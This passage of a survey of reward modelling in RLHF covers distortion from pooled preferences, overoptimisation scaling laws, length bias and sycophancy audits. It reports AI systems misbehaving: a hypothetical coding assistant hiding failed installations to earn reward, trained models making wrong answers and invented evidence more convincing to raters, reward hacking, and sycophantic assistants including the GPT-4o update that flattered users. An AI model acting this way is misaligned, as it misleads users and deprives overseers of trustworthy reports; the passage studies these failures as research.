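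The Borda count gives little weight to extreme values, which hurts the students who need grants but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands. As with many voting rules, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Averaging scores has the same problem, since anyone can give a 1 to a response they only mildly dislike.

### How much value users can lose

The 60/40 example depends on people always picking the response they value more. If they make mistakes, a strong preference shows up more reliably than a weak one, and B can win. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has their own values between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability

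$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big)$$

where $u$ is that person's value for a response and $\kappa$ measures how closely choices follow values. In the example, B wins the pooled comparisons whenever $\kappa$ is below about 8.

The team then asked how much average value a training method could lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could have had twice as much. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

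$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with comparisons from unlimited numbers of people.

| $\kappa$ | A's share of wins in the 60/40 example | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 44% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 53% | 5.00 |
| No mistakes | 60% | No finite guarantee |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because people who never make mistakes choose the same option whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

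A version of the team's construction shows where the loss comes from. Let $\kappa$ be 10, and suppose 31.6% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68.4% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every possible comparison then splits 50/50, so comparisons can't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average value is 0.316 and theirs is 0.068. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it shifts the probability of each choice only enough to offset their smaller number.

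The best reply is to keep track of who made each comparison. In this example, the people who love the special response would pick it nearly every time, so a method that linked each person's answers could identify them. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person can be enough to infer the mix of preferences in a population. Best-of-three choices can do something similar. Professional labellers make far more than two comparisons each, so developers often already have a record of who made which comparisons and discard it when they pool the labels.

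Standard RLHF can do worse than the best guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a limit on how far the policy moves, its worst-case distortion is at most the square of the minimum. When $\kappa$ is large, it is also at least about $\kappa$, which is twice the minimum. With a limit on how far the policy moves, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

Their example of exponential growth has three responses. C is the best, and nearly all the comparisons include it. Most people get a little value from A and none from B, while a tiny minority love B. A and B both usually lose to C, but the minority's votes make B win slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. The starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps C rare. Training therefore favors B over A, even though B is worthless to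 nearly everyone.

This case arises only when people compare responses that the starting model hardly ever produces. Developers usually take their pairs from the starting model or a recent policy, and the team leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the pairs come from the starting model. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF because both rely on the same Bradley-Terry fit.

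### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses are preferred to those of any other policy at least half the time, on average. It doesn't reduce the comparisons to a single score per response. The policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to produce the preferred response.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Nash learning yields a policy that produces each response a third of the time, and no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time.

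Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. This holds regardless of which pairs people compared and how far the policy is allowed to move from the starting model.

The guarantee covers the worst case, but Nash learning can still choose poorly in ordinary cases. In the 60/40 example without mistakes, A beats B, so Nash learning always produces A and users get 0.60 instead of 0.88. When C is added, the reward model switches to B, the better response, but Nash learning still produces A because A beats both B and C.

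*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that preparing for the strongest possible opponent makes the method more pessimistic than reward-based training and may not suit a generative model. The method is also vulnerable to errors in the estimated preferences. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a version that maximises the worst win rate across a range of plausible preferences, which makes the policy less sensitive to these errors but even more cautious.

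*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The method learns from one comparison per person and adjusts its responses to the groups a user belongs to. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to move far enough to produce it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

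They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as the true values and using them to simulate one comparison per person. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

| Method | Coffees | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
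| Adjusted to groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, picking a coffee at random was better than Nash learning on everyone's comparisons. Random choice did badly on the sky question because two of the six answers were wrong.

The losses were modest, even though the simulated people made no mistakes and so no theoretical guarantee applied. The worst case may be a poor guide to typical losses. But the team also kept every policy fairly close to choosing each option with equal probability, which limits how bad any policy could be. They chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so the benefit may be smaller for groups that a company picks in advance.

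All these results take average value as the goal, but other goals are possible. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. Liu, Shi and Sun list four possible targets: an average, a separate target for each group, personalised values and a robust compromise. Which of these is right can't be determined by statistics.

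### What raters cannot see

In the college example, the labellers had information that the reward model didn't have. The reverse also happens, when the policy does something that labellers can't see.

Suppose a coding assistant installs software and the labeller sees only its final report. The installation can succeed, fail with an error message, or fail after the assistant has hidden the error. The labeller can't tell the last case from a success. If 90% of clean reports (those showing no error) come from real successes at the time of labelling, a sensible labeller might value a clean report at 0.9 and a visible error at 0. A reward model trained on those judgements would also give a hidden failure 0.9.

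Now suppose 40% of installations fail whatever the assistant does. An assistant that reports its failures earns an average reward of 0.54, and one that hides them earns 0.9. Training therefore rewards hiding failures, even though hiding them leaves users worse informed and doesn't make more installations succeed. As hidden failures become more common, clean reports become less trustworthy, but the reward model still gives them the same score.

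Collecting more labels won't show how bad hidden failures are, because labellers can't tell these failures from successes and would give the same labels whether the failures were harmless or disastrous. Absolute scores have the same problem.

Developers can give labellers more information, such as the full log or the results of automatic tests, or time to run the software. They could also try to correct for labellers' assumptions about what they couldn't see, but ordinary labels don't record those assumptions. Ziegler's labellers had the source texts and may still have checked summaries only for copying, so labellers need time to use the evidence as well as access to it.

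### Judging decisions instead of results

The methods so far also assume that people choose the option with more of what they value. Christiano and colleagues, for example, modelled people's choices between video clips by adding up the rewards within each clip. But a person may instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2023), by Knox and colleagues, considers the alternative that people choose by regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point.

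Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger and every step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. Most people would surely pick the first clip. Its regret is 0, because the robot took the shortest route. The second clip's regret is 4, because the robot will now need nine steps in total instead of five. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

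If a developer fits summed rewards to those choices anyway, the reward model learns that a step towards the charger is worth 2 more than a step away. The comparisons determine only this difference, because both clips have the same number of steps. Rewards of +1 and −1 fit the choices, and so do +2 and 0. With +1 and −1, the robot goes to its charger, but with +2 and 0 it can earn an average of 1 per step by pacing back and forth. Given enough time, pacing earns more total reward than arriving.

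Developers can tell people to judge only what happens in the clip, as Christiano's team did, or fit a formula that assumes people judge by regret. For a single response to a prompt, both assumptions give the same answer, because the reward of the best possible response is the same for both options and cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. The choice of assumption matters for robots and AI agents that work through many steps, where people may judge only part of the job.

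Scores can have this problem too, as with the virtual dog, whose trainers partly scored its improvement over its usual behaviour.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The work covered so far aims to satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one, but a good doctor has a duty to be truthful, and the patient's choice is only one consideration. A reward model that predicted the patient's choice more accurately would be no better as a guide to what the doctor should say.

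Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, question whether preferences are well defined enough to measure. RLHF assumes that preferences exist and that numbers can represent them, both of which have long been controversial. Some economists argue that preferences are extremely hard to measure because people also have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke. Others argue that what researchers call a preference is a mixture of habits, social norms, duties and legal limits. Preferences also change with experience, while reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward.

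The practical defence is that developers need some signal to train on, and people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. Comparisons also don't have to express personal taste, because developers can tell labellers to apply a standard, such as picking the more truthful response. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and others at DeepMind that described the approach as neutral between ethical theories, given enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues reply that the organisation building a product then has to say which ethics it chose and whose preferences it counted.

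They accept that reward models are useful, but describe them as targets for training "rather than an accurate representation of human values". This is a reasonable defence of using preferences as a proxy, especially where people largely agree and can check the answer. It gives much less support to heavily optimising a policy against a reward model when people disagree or can't see what the policy did.

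### What absolute scores would change

| Limit | Would scores remove it? |
|---|---|
| Importance across prompts | Yes, if a point means the same on every prompt |
| People who value responses differently | Yes, for average value, if everyone uses the same scale |
| Parts of the behaviour that raters can't see | No |
| Judgements of decisions instead of results | No, unless raters score only the results |
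| Preferences as the wrong target | No |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained with squared error on each person's true values learns the average of those values. In the 60/40 example, it would score A at 0.60 and B at 0.88, which is the right order. The proof assumes that the numbers mean the same thing for everyone, which isn't guaranteed for real ratings.

Standardising the scores can bring the problem back. If each person in the example rates only A and B, standardising gives A 0.71 and B −0.71 for everyone in the majority, and the reverse for everyone in the minority. The averages are then 0.14 for A and −0.14 for B, so A wins again, because standardising has made the majority's mild preference and the minority's strong one the same size. The effect is smaller when each person rates many responses, because a mild preference on one prompt then stays small compared with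 that person's other preferences. But no calculation can show whether a labeller who gives extreme scores cares more or just uses more of the scale.

Ratings can also miss the importance of a prompt. A labeller using a 1 to 7 scale might give a dangerous drug dose 1 and a safe one 7, then give a terrible birthday poem 1 and a lovely one 7. Both improvements are worth six points because the labeller judged each response by what its own prompt asked for. The ratings would separate developer 1 from developer 2 only if labellers were instructed to consider each prompt's importance.

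## Experiments that optimise against a reward model

A policy optimised heavily against a reward model produces more and more of whatever that model scores too highly. Studying the policy's behaviour is therefore a good way to find out what the reward model has learned.

### Half a goal and a shortcut

Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent with a reward model that had learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. The agent kept rallies going but never tried to score. A program made the comparisons from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The cause was probably the choice of clips, because a beginner at Pong rarely wins a point and the early clips would have shown many lost points and hardly any winning shots. When the team collected comparisons throughout training, 3,300 were enough for the agent to match or nearly match one trained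 on the true score.

Even with fresh labels, the summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues failed in a different way, copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries of each kind. The copying summarisers made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the models trained to imitate human-written summaries.

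Accuracy doesn't fully explain the labellers' preferences. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also preferred those three sentences to the trained policy's summaries slightly more than half the time. These results fit the team's suspicion that some labellers were just checking for copying, but nobody measured how the labellers worked.

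Better supervision of labellers is the obvious remedy, and Stiennon and colleagues report that their later summarisers did more than copy. But Stiennon's team also trained the policy on human-written summaries first. When Ziegler's team tried that, copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news. These summaries were less accurate (11 and 20 out of 30), and labellers preferred the copied ones by a wide margin. So it isn't clear how much of the later improvement came from better labels.

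### Real quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could train a policy against a reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. When the team used ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, to pick the best of several summaries, quality also peaked and then fell, but the peak came earlier and was much lower than with a learned reward model.

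Measuring such curves with human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. They could then check the gold score, which they treated as the truth, at every stage.

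The gold score rose and then fell, and it followed a simple formula. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold scores were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both depend on the proxy. The scores are in standard deviations above the starting model's average.

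For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so anyone can work out the whole curve. The table uses made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Responses sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. In this example, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from 10. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

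Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. The gold score then rises half as fast as the proxy score and never drops. A drop requires errors that get worse as responses become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

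One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score than the sponge. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which is also wrong, but the gold model scored it above the sponge. One riddle is little evidence about the average, but it shows that the gold model is also just a reward model and can make mistakes. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from the gold model that supplies its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

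### The effect of size and data

Larger proxies were more robust. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss from 0.693, the level of random guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over those comparisons reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

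Gao and colleagues didn't find a neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the task as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting model is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is small, the policy can't use everything the comparisons reveal, and if $K$ is large, it starts to exploit the proxy's errors.

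They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The team picked responses from a fixed set, without training a policy, and used no human labels.

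Evidence on how the policy's size affects overoptimisation is mixed. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward further, ending with higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. It also cites a study of methods like direct preference optimisation, which show the same rise and fall. In that study, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

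### Brakes, fresh labels and ensembles

Quality depends on how far the policy moves, which a KL penalty limits. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A limit on optimisation is still useful if developers know where to set it. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so doubling $M$ adds about 0.7 to the budget. In best-of-n sampling, that roughly means doubling $n$.

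Fresh labels can raise the peak itself. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split training into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the final score rises by

$$\beta d \ln k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy at the peak scores 1.36. Covering the same distance in two rounds would add 0.94, and adding another 0.94 would take four rounds in total. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and the team expects the calculation to fail when the rounds become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

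A third remedy is to train several reward models and trust a response only if they all score it highly. If three models give a response 5, 1 and 0.5, their average is 2.2, but their minimum is 0.5. Using the minimum protects the policy from one model's overly high score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this cautious scoring in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a gold reward model in place of people. It nearly eliminated the fall in best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If all three models overrate long answers, for example, the minimum score for a long answer will also be too high.

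### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied of these shared mistakes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences, and responses became longer every time. They then compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length, which shows how much of the gain would remain if length hadn't changed.

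They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. Its reward was highest at a target length and decreased for shorter or longer outputs. The win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Preferences | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
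|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labellers) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (AI responses written to be better or worse) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward formula based only on length did about as well as the learned reward models, though the judges were language models, which may favour long answers. The policy trained on length must also have learned something else, because on WebGPT it beat the starting model with responses averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to add real description.

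The WebGPT preferences were only slightly biased towards length, as always choosing the longer response would match 56% of the labels. Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt, because length was an easy pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard. The model scored the two responses almost equally in most training pairs. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, and so did most of its confident mistakes.

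No remedy worked on all three datasets:

- **Balancing the data** so that longer and shorter responses won equally often worked well on Stack. Responses shrank to 148 tokens, and judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation with length.
- **Tripling the KL penalty** almost halved the length of WebGPT responses, but judges preferred the ordinary policy on every dataset.
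- **Subtracting a penalty for length** stopped the reward from improving at all on two of the datasets.

Length matters to people too, sometimes for good reason, because a longer summary can cover more. In the Reddit project, length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. But the reward model gave length too much weight. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested a public dataset of preferences from Stanford and found that neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

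### Answers that mislead the raters

In all these cases, a careful person could see that something had gone wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can also produce errors that people miss, using two tasks for which they knew the correct answers. In one, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and raters had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, it wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one.

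| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

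Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

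For the programming result, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. It chose this reward after noticing that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The time limit also matters. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read the passages, which were about 5,000 tokens long, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time would surely catch more errors, but many real preference labels come from people who spend only about a minute on each.

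The remedies for overoptimisation don't address this problem. If the same raters gave fresh labels, they would approve the same wrong answers, and every model in an ensemble would learn from that approval. Raters need more time or help, such as critiques written by another AI system. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of such help have checked whether it works on convincing errors.

### Accuracy and usefulness

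Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is a reasonable first check. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that proxy reward models with the same loss on new comparisons were about equally good at picking from 1,000 responses, whether that loss resulted from their size or their data. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments, people liked policies trained with AI-labelled reward models as much as those trained with human-labelled ones, although the AI-labelled reward models were less accurate.

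In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra argue that we should expect such mismatches because the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation each have a different measure of success. An improvement at one stage therefore may not carry over to the next.

Rare errors are one reason. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that one in every thousand responses is bad and gets the top score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But best-of-1,000 sampling will pick one of these bad responses 63% of the time, because that is the chance that the sample contains at least one.

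Held-out comparisons also usually come from an earlier policy. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the Reddit project's supervised models, but on about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the policies trained with human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of those later pairs. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model can improve the current policy should test it on that policy's responses.

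Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the push towards a response is

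$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar{r}\big]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the policy produces each a third of the time.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B and C | Pairs ranked correctly | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.003 |
| Second | 2, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.333 |

The second model makes a mistake, but the policy learns to prefer A a hundred times faster with it. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose score gaps are wide on some prompts and tiny on others. The gaps also depend on which responses the policy produces, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another. Wide gaps also speed up learning from the reward model's mistakes, so they aren't always good.

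Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the link between accuracy and usefulness for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts from people, and the reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses instead of two. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The scores predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-n sampling, but were less reliable for reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could train a policy badly if the two came from different base models. The team therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of simply downloading the top-ranked one.

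## What deployed assistants show

The experiments on overoptimisation mostly used questions with known answers, or a second model in place of people. Released assistants serve people whose wishes nobody has written down, and the companies that train these assistants publish only part of their methods. Their reports and the public preference datasets still show whose judgements went into these systems, and OpenAI has described one large failure in some detail.

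### Whose judgements count

The contractors who judged InstructGPT's responses were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, while most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could misread what a customer wanted. They told the contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, which probably prevented many of the worst misreadings.

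Labellers also didn't know how people would use a response. Early in the project they marked whether each response was potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation. The team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group.

OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the model. The researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases. The customers supplied prompts, and a customer may want something its own users don't, such as keeping them on a platform as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its employees, which biased the group towards those employees' contacts. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

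### Agreement in the comparison data

Letting users judge the answers to their own questions is one way to close the gap between labeller and user. But people may like an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tailors its answers to gain approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

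To see whether human judgements encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they don't differ, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that people seem to give the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with 23 named features in place of a neural network. It predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

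Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a preference. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response with a favored feature would win at most about 56% of otherwise equal pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. But training can magnify small effects, as it did with the slight preference for longer answers in WebGPT's labels.

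### Flattering answers against correct ones

Sharma and colleagues also tested judges with 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the correction didn't explain the error, while the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a similar reward model. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

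Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five workers judged each pair without internet access, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Their errors are therefore evidence of how easily a good argument can fool a non-expert, as in the controlled tests of misleading answers, but little evidence of how much people favor answers that agree with them.

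Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

In another test, the team prompted a model to flatter and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses still agreed with the user. With a perfect judge, about 25% would have, presumably because no response in those cases corrected the mistake. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a response that agreed with the user even though a truthful one was available.

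### Agreement that the user deserves

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, but a count of agreeable responses doesn't distinguish this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tried to separate the two cases by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and grade each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out ties.

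| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset (crowd workers choosing as if they were the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong, the datasets conflicted. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, judges in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while judges in Community Alignment preferred it 2.3 points less often. Differences in instructions and judges may explain this, but the prompts and responses also differed.

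*ELEPHANT* (2025) found similarly uneven results across 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

These audits weaken the explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. A reward model could still learn to favor agreement from good labels. If most users in the data are right, agreement predicts a good response, and the reward model may keep rewarding it when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to test it.

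### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. After seeing how the updated model behaved, the company changed its standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

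The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

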